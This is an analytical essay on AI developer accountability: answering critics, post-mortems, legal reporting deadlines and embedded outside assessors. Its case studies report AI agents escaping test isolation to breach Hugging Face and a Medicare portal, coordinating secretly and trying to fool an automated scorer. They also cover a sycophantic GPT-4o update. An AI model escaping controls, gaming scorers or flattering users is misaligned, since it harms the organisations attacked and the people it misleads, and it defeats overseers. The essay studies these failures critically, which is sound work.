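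Anthropic's figure of 0.03% was useful context for anyone who feared that Fable was spoiling ordinary coding work. It did not answer people who thought a tool should never secretly give worse answers. They already had the context they needed, because the system card had described what Anthropic was doing. Many people on social media also insisted that the true rate must be much higher. They may well have been wrong, but Anthropic could hardly blame them for guessing when it had designed the safeguard so that users would not notice it.

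When a company replies that a critic is missing a fact, the reply is evasive if the company withholds that fact but could safely publish it, or if the critic's argument would hold even with that fact. A reader can test for this by asking what the critic would have to learn to withdraw the complaint. If the reply gives no clue, the company is asking for trust without giving a reason.

Developers can supply a lot of context without publishing everything. The simplest way is to publish a date or rounded number, such as the share of attacks that monitoring catches within an hour. If even that is too sensitive, the developer can show the evidence to the critic under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement has to leave her free to say whether she has changed her mind, or it will merely silence her. Or an independent reviewer can read the material and publish a conclusion in their own words.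 This costs more and takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for serious disputes.

### Critics who had the context

Some critics have worked at the company. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He and Balesni had also led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Over the summer, Balesni had argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models that hide this reasoning.

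The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. The researchers had been talking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

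On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of the leak and wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, ensure people could still monitor its models' reasoning, and let its researchers continue talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

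OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its "research leaders", which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. The company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers about monitoring, said contracts with outside assessors were almost ready, and declined to discuss individual cases further.

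The researchers dispute almost all of what OpenAI said about them. They say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending him a proposal. In posts quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Wang says OpenAI told her she had lost her job for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

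OpenAI has a reasonable case. Model designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic also excluded them from what its staff may share with METR. Disappearing messages leave an investigator with nothing to check, even if Korbak is right that people across Silicon Valley consider them good security practice. OpenAI said the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings. thezvi reported that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but accepted that a company in this position may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. The researchers also have an obvious interest in their own version of events.

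Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave specific accounts under their own names, which OpenAI could contradict if they were false, while OpenAI made a general accusation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. The researchers say they never disclosed anything confidential, so they were not claiming the right to leak that current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sought in 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), those staff asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

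Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but they can judge OpenAI's answer. The three people it dismissed had about as much context as anybody on whether AI models are becoming harder to monitor, and OpenAI sensibly did not claim otherwise. But the company has evidence about why they lost their jobs that they say they have not seen. It defended its silence by saying that employment matters are private. That would be a good reason to say nothing about their conduct, but not to accuse them publicly of a serious breach and then withhold the details, because they cannot defend themselves without knowing what they are accused of.

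OpenAI could have said only that it did not retaliate against the researchers. It could also have given each of them written reasons and let them decide whether to publish, since the privacy at stake is largely theirs. If the evidence contained trade secrets, an outside lawyer could have read it and reported whether it supported the dismissals. OpenAI could also have agreed to write the rules that the letter asked for, which its note did not mention, without revealing anything about anyone.

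Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They gave the company until 13 November to reply.

### Answering a different question

A company can also reply to a criticism with something that is true and reflects well on it but doesn't address the criticism. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar reply in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to cut air pollution across 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan's measures would still make economic sense if some states dropped out. The agency replied, in effect, that the plan would legally remain in force in the remaining states. The majority thought this did not answer the question and suspended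 the plan while the case continued. Four justices dissented, partly because they doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough.

In October 2026 a committee of British MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the safety and security of their AI agents. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told them OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it didn't refuse enough" and was not aligned well enough. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he called this evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

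OpenAI gave up a launch, which costs money. This is evidence that it cares about more than speed, since a company that cared only about speed would probably have gone ahead. LBC does not quote the question he was answering, so it may have been a good reply. But the decision reveals little about whether the agents OpenAI already runs are secure, or why some of them had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so an MP who wanted to know those things would have had to ask again.

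Duff Gordon's description of the problem also differs from the one OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave in September. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain says the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Duff Gordon described too few refusals, which is a different fault, since a model can accept a harmless task and then exceed its permissions while doing it. He may have been simplifying for a committee. Even so, a developer should give legislators the same reasons its safety staff give the press, and the easiest way is to read from the release record.

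An omission can have the same effect as an irrelevant reply. The House Democrats say two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. They complain that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. Before a developer sends an answer, someone who did not write it should list the critic's questions and mark where the draft answers each one.

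### What restores trust, and what a developer owes

Psychologists have tested which answers make people trust an accused person again. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004), participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. The accountant was accused either of not knowing the tax rules well enough or of breaking them on purpose, and then either apologised or denied responsibility.

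An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about honesty. This is probably because people think a competent person can make a mistake and learn from it, but take one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character, so admitting to it confirms their fears. In a second experiment, evidence emerged after the accountant had responded. Those who had apologised were trusted more if the evidence showed guilt, and those who had denied the accusation were trusted more if it showed innocence.

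These results give a company accused of dishonesty a reason to deny it or to call its actions a misjudgement. Critics accused Anthropic of secretly sabotaging its users, and the company apologised for making a bad trade-off. That description may be accurate, and thezvi thought it was the company's real reasoning. It is also likely to lose the company the least trust, which is one reason to want more detail about how Anthropic made the decision.

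Saying little also carries risk. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, in two countries, of people who declined to confirm or deny an accusation. Their silence neither dispelled suspicions of dishonesty, as a denial might have, nor showed a willingness to improve, as an apology might have. A company may therefore lose trust even when it stays silent for a good reason, such as protecting a former employee's privacy.

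Disclosing damaging facts about one's own side works better than letting opponents reveal them first. Lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder." Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested it on 257 students who followed a mock criminal trial and 148 who followed a civil one. Some heard no damaging evidence, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it first from the side it hurt. In both trials, the evidence did less damage when the side it hurt brought it up first, apparently because this made that side more credible. But Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the benefit vanished when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to the jurors.

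Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard before anyone discovered it, but got very little credit. The mock jurors all heard the admission, whereas few Fable 5 users would have read that part of the system card. A disclosure placed where hardly anyone will look can seem more like concealment once a critic finds it.

In most of these experiments, people judged a stranger once, based on a few minutes of material. An AI company faces the same critics for years, and new evidence keeps emerging from its documents and employees, so a false denial is riskier for the company than for the accountant. But the company would owe people the truth even if a denial were certain to work. Users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves, and people are worse off if they regain trust in a company that is still hiding one.

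Disclosing a problem before a critic does, known as "stealing thunder", also makes people give it less weight, even though the facts are equally true whoever reveals them. The weakness Dr Shah reported would be just as dangerous if the developer had found it first, and the developer should tell its customers about it either way.

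## Post-mortems after an incident

When a deployed model harms someone or comes close to it, the developer owes people a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, what the company knew at the time and what it will change. The timing is difficult because people want an explanation on the first day, when the developer knows least, but waiting until the company understands everything may leave victims exposed.

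### The order of work

A developer can manage this by publishing in stages and working in a fixed order:

1. Contain the problem.
2. Tell the people it harmed.
3. Publish a first statement, marked as provisional.
4. Reconstruct the timeline.
5. Explain the decisions as they looked at the time.
6. Name the causes and the changes.
7. Publish the full account.
8. Correct it when new facts emerge.

While containing the problem, the team should copy the logs before it deletes or rebuilds anything, or nobody can work out later what happened. The developer should tell the people harmed before it tells the public, since they may need to change passwords or disregard advice. If it can't identify them, it has to warn them through its public statement.

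A provisional statement can be short if it separates what the company knows from what it is still checking. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a good example, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, days after detecting a break-in. The company said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, that it had found no tampering with public models, and that it did not yet know whether the break-in had affected customers' data.

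The team should build the timeline from logs and messages before it interviews anyone, because people who know how an incident ended tend to remember having expected it. The timeline should include the alarms that staff looked at and dismissed. For each important decision, the team should then record the options, the evidence people had and the reasons for their choice. To limit outcome bias, no one should judge the decision until this record is complete.

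### Blameless post-mortems and responsibility

People hide mistakes that could get them fired. The aviation industry found a partial solution after December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood their approach instructions. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

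In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly, although crimes and accidents don't qualify.

Software companies later applied the same idea to outages. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers there could describe what they had done, and what they had expected to happen, without fear of punishment. People running a blameless post-mortem assume that a competent person's mistake made sense to that person at the time, and ask why. If a company sacks an engineer for ignoring an alarm, it may never learn that the alarm had gone off falsely forty times that week.

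One objection to post-mortems that always blame "the process" is that nobody has to answer for designing the process or for overruling the people who complained about it.

The objection is weaker in aviation, because other bodies assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of a crash, and the law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a damages suit. Courts and regulators decide separately who pays damages and who loses a licence. An AI company usually writes its own post-mortem, and often nobody else investigates.

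A developer should protect staff who made honest errors, such as an engineer who misread an alert at three in the morning, so that they can speak freely. It should still say which executive or committee approved the decision. An executive who launches a model against advice had time to think and the authority to wait, so she should expect to explain herself. A blameless process should not protect anyone who conceals evidence.

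### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea. In another, it said it was proud of someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

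By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first post on GPT-4o's sycophancy on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). Willison called the post "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days after that first post, OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

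| Question | Post of 29 April | Account of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| What made the model sycophantic? | OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback | Several changes that had looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check |
| Why did testing miss it? | No explanation | OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its other tests had gone well |
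| Did anyone have doubts? | No mention | Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Why did OpenAI release it anyway? | No mention | A small group of users had liked it, and OpenAI gave that more weight |
| What would change? | Better training, more user testing and wider evaluations | OpenAI would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the measurements looked good, and would publish known limitations with its updates |

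OpenAI's 29 April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was the right length for a first statement. Its main fault was that OpenAI presented one cause as the explanation without saying that a fuller account was coming. Readers could have concluded that the company had merely miscalculated how to use feedback, when its own testers had noticed something odd before the launch.

In May, OpenAI explained its decision to release the update much as a post-mortem should. Test scores were good and trial users were happy, but a few experts had vague misgivings. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those misgivings alone and decided not to, which it now described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage and thought its biggest miss was giving the numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

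Whether the decision was bad or just unlucky depends partly on how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI did not say. If they felt uneasy about every update, overruling them was more understandable. But releasing the update without testing for sycophancy was a mistake given what the company knew then. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and a few more days of testing would have done little harm.

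The May account still had gaps. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the update, how OpenAI had told users that the model had given them harmful encouragement, and what tests showed that the fixes worked. OpenAI had published no technical details of the fixes and arranged no independent check. The question about users seems to me the most serious, because someone who stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's encouragement may never read OpenAI's blog. A notice inside ChatGPT could have reached the people who had used the faulty version.

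### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents, copies of the models that worked without step-by-step human direction, reached the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

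When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible and had already reported it to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. OpenAI connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

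OpenAI (2026) admitted in that first statement that its models were responsible. It called its findings preliminary and promised to share more when the investigation was complete. These were good choices, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI had not said what data its agents had accessed or for how long. OpenAI's description of how the agents got in also differed from Hugging Face's.

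The announcement's headline was "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". The National also quoted Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who said that if he had committed criminal hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team.

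The charge is largely fair. Readers could not tell from the headline that OpenAI's models were the attackers. Further down, OpenAI cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute as showing that models such as its own GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long cyber operations, and it invited security teams to apply for access. In OpenAI's defence, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked it for collaborating and said he believed it had meant no harm, so "partner" accurately described its role in the clean-up. Lawyers would probably have admitted less than OpenAI did. But OpenAI could easily have written an accurate headline, such as "Our models broke into Hugging Face during a test".

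Gebru also complained that people were discussing "rogue" models instead of OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, similarly said that if a chemical leaked into a town, nobody would marvel at how potent it was. OpenAI had chosen the test, reduced the safeguards and built the isolation that failed. A post-mortem can describe what the agents did in any amount of detail, provided it also explains those choices.

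Other researchers wanted facts about the attack. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported requests from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of its founders, who asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. For a week, Hugging Face, the victim, told the public more about the attack than OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

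The additions were useful, though. OpenAI had originally described one of the models as "pre-release", and now explained that the model was a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. It put the dated update above the original text and left the old wording in place, so readers could see what had changed.

### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company called the breach a "warning shot" and described the agents' behaviour, its own security failures and its planned changes in far more detail than before. It also disclosed that staff had seen several earlier signs of trouble.

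| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July problem did not recognise the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
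| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity by agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The admission is important because the 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

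The report is much weaker on why people acted as they did. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages, yet eight days later the leaders in charge did not understand this. It is unclear from the report whether nobody had told them or they had heard about it and thought it harmless. The on-call staff may have assumed that agents in a hacking test would naturally behave like hackers, which would have been an understandable mistake, but OpenAI did not give their reasoning in its account of that day. OpenAI said that the report focused on technical lessons and that the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

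The report also attributes the wrong advice to "on-call response staff" but doesn't identify who decided to resume testing on 7 July. A blameless post-mortem should instead be most specific about the people with the most authority. If two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, as the House Democrats say, the timeline should include those warnings too.

### Six days inside OpenAI

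OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate at its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their investigation appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report and is separate from the pilot review that METR and Redwood published on 22 October.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but the investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that tried to prevent another attack only by hiding the answers better would leave that motive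 in place.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested, about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and instructions. As METR (2026) explained, the investigators agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

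They originally had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of data were incomplete, and they ended up with six days, about 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Many transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents made errors, sometimes missed large amounts of data and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

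Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, called the result "not exactly a complete study". That is true, and the investigators had listed most of the reasons themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) likewise describes the work as constrained by limited access and capacity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text and comment on its tone, but the investigators took no payment and said they had marked any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

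Their report is good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly, which was outside their remit. The Decoder had reported in July that METR wanted independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Those investigations would have to include the company's decisions.

An investigation also depends on staff who are willing to talk. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, lost his job five weeks after the report appeared. Whatever the reason, his former colleagues may be more guarded with the next investigators.

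### Medicare, and Anthropic's tests

During an internal test on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past restrictions on a Services Australia website and retrieved non-public files. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

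OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach until it reviewed old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

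OpenAI failed twice in the 84 days between the access and the email. It took up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done, which suggests poor monitoring, and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI blamed the second delay on "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

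Checking the facts first is sensible before a public announcement, but it is a poor reason to delay telling the website's owner. Anyone else who found the same flaw during those 29 days could have used it. OpenAI could have called Australia's cybersecurity agency in August, said that it might be wrong, and sent the details later. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's did not meet this standard, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Australia's ABC. The email did describe the flaw and offer a briefing, so the main problems were that OpenAI sent it late and to the wrong place.

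On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare incident was apparently not among them, although the company had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible and details later. The delay is reasonable for public disclosure, since details could help attackers before the affected system's owner fixes the flaw, but the owner needs to be told quickly.

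Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

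Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. When one developer reports an incident of this kind, the others should search their own logs for similar ones, as OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare access shows. This would also let them tell victims before anyone else does.

### How long the companies took

The table counts days from each event. For Hugging Face, it starts on 11 July, when the agents first broke in.

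| Event | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | First public statement | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | 2 | 4, through its public post | 4 | 7 |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July 2026 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 46 |
| Medicare access, 18 June 2026 | 55 at most | 84 | About 98, from Australia's prime minister | 107 at most, on OpenAI's website |

Anthropic's three breaches happened on different dates, so they do not fit in one table row. The earliest happened sometime in April, and the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Anthropic described its wider changes 32 days after that.

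OpenAI was quickest to disclose the GPT-4o fault, which huge numbers of users could see. It was slower to disclose the Hugging Face attack, although the victim had already noticed it, and slowest with the Medicare incident, which apparently nobody outside the company had noticed. With only three cases, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if outside pressure drives disclosure. Developers therefore need firm disclosure deadlines most for incidents that only they know about.

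OpenAI took 46 days to publish a full account of the Hugging Face breach, but that figure can mislead because the company had far more to investigate than with GPT-4o. Seven weeks is a defensible time for a report of that size if the developer tells victims immediately and updates the public regularly. The Medicare incident was much smaller, and the fullest public timeline came from the Australian government, which released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November.

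### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
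| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | New York State |
| EU Code, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

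The Code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer should take a similar staged approach with the public.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a lot out, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has actually caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might fit, since the agents evaded controls and experimented with falsifying their own records, but OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe was no greater. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed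 a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

If the Code's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, and it had already told the public by then. OpenAI emailed the Medicare notice on 10 September, later than every standard deadline in the table would have allowed. Counting from 12 August, 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, five days on 17 August and 15 days on 27 August.

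None of these three rules would have required that email, because they make developers report to officials, not to the organisation a model has broken into. Data protection law may require such a notice, but usually only if the incident involved personal data. Developers should set their own deadline for warning the owner of an affected system. New York's 72 hours would be a reasonable choice, starting when staff first have good reason to think their model was responsible, even without proof.

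## Giving outside assessors access and the right to publish

A developer writes its own release record and post-mortem. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the company has since altered these documents, but they can rarely check whether it told the truth in them. An outside assessor can help by examining evidence that the public cannot see and publishing its conclusion.

The value of an outside assessor's conclusion depends on what the assessor got to see. In April 2026, the UK's AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a general way around them in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testing had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of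 the safeguards it released, because AISI's finding was about an earlier version.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In such tests, assessors mostly use the model through the same kind of connection as customers. The tests can show what a model can do, but not how the company uses it internally or what happens when one of the company's agents sets off an alarm. To let assessors examine those things, a developer can host an embedded assessment, in which they get nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices.

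Having assessors work on site can also protect secrets. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock and colleagues note that remote testers often need login credentials that thieves could steal, whereas on-site assessors can use the company's devices. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems.

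### What readers have to trust

Someone who reads an assessor's conclusion without the evidence is trusting the assessor instead of the company. They have to believe that the assessor is competent and honest, that the company showed it a fair sample of the evidence, and that the assessor was free to publish what it found.

Testing methods are immature, so even a competent, honest assessor with complete access can be wrong about how a model will behave after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

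The best sign that assessors are free to publish is that they have published something unwelcome to the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, with access to non-public material, and wrote that Anthropic's case did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Readers could learn from the review without seeing the confidential material. One critical review doesn't prove that METR would publish a harsher one, but it is better evidence of that than several favorable reviews would be.

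### Scope and access

The developer and the assessor should agree on terms in writing before work begins. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes an early finding may look for reasons to limit access.

The first decision is the scope of the assessment. A narrow question takes less work to answer and exposes fewer secrets, while an open brief lets assessors find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to access, and whether its models behave as intended during training and use. They also urge developers to extend assessments to the protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model elsewhere.

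Critics of a release would also want to know how the company uses its test results to make a decision. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, plans to study this at OpenAI in 2027, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Few topics would be more useful to them, because even a very good system card rarely shows how much a particular result affected the decision.

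Assessors of infrastructure can either test a system or read the company's description of it. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors the same access as company staff who do similar work, and explaining any refusal to them. Live tests can set off false alarms, though the developer can label the assessors' activity so that its security team recognises it. Live tests can also be expensive, so the contract should specify who pays. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

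Staff can tell assessors things that nobody has written down, including where they think the safeguards are weakest. But an engineer may also reveal unrelated company secrets in casual conversation. The company can reduce that risk by choosing the interviewees, but this can also keep assessors away from employees who have doubts. It would do better to exclude certain topics and let the assessors choose whom to interview. Even then, some employees may watch what they say or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

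Documents such as agent logs, incident reports and board minutes let assessors check what the staff tell them. Lawyers reasonably object to sharing these because an assessor's files could end up in court. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach. This risk is real for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026, the same week the company announced its new assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

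An assessor can promise to warn the company about any legal demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the remaining risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

### How long assessors stay

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. A fixed period like this is easy to plan, but nobody knows in advance how long it takes to understand an unfamiliar system, and assessors may drop a surprising lead because they are running out of time. The developer and the assessors can instead agree to continue until the assessors have answered certain questions, with a maximum length in case they can't agree on what counts as an answer.

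Charnock and colleagues prefer permanent, on-site assessors, because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors who work inside a company for years may become too sympathetic to it, so colleagues based elsewhere should review their findings from time to time.

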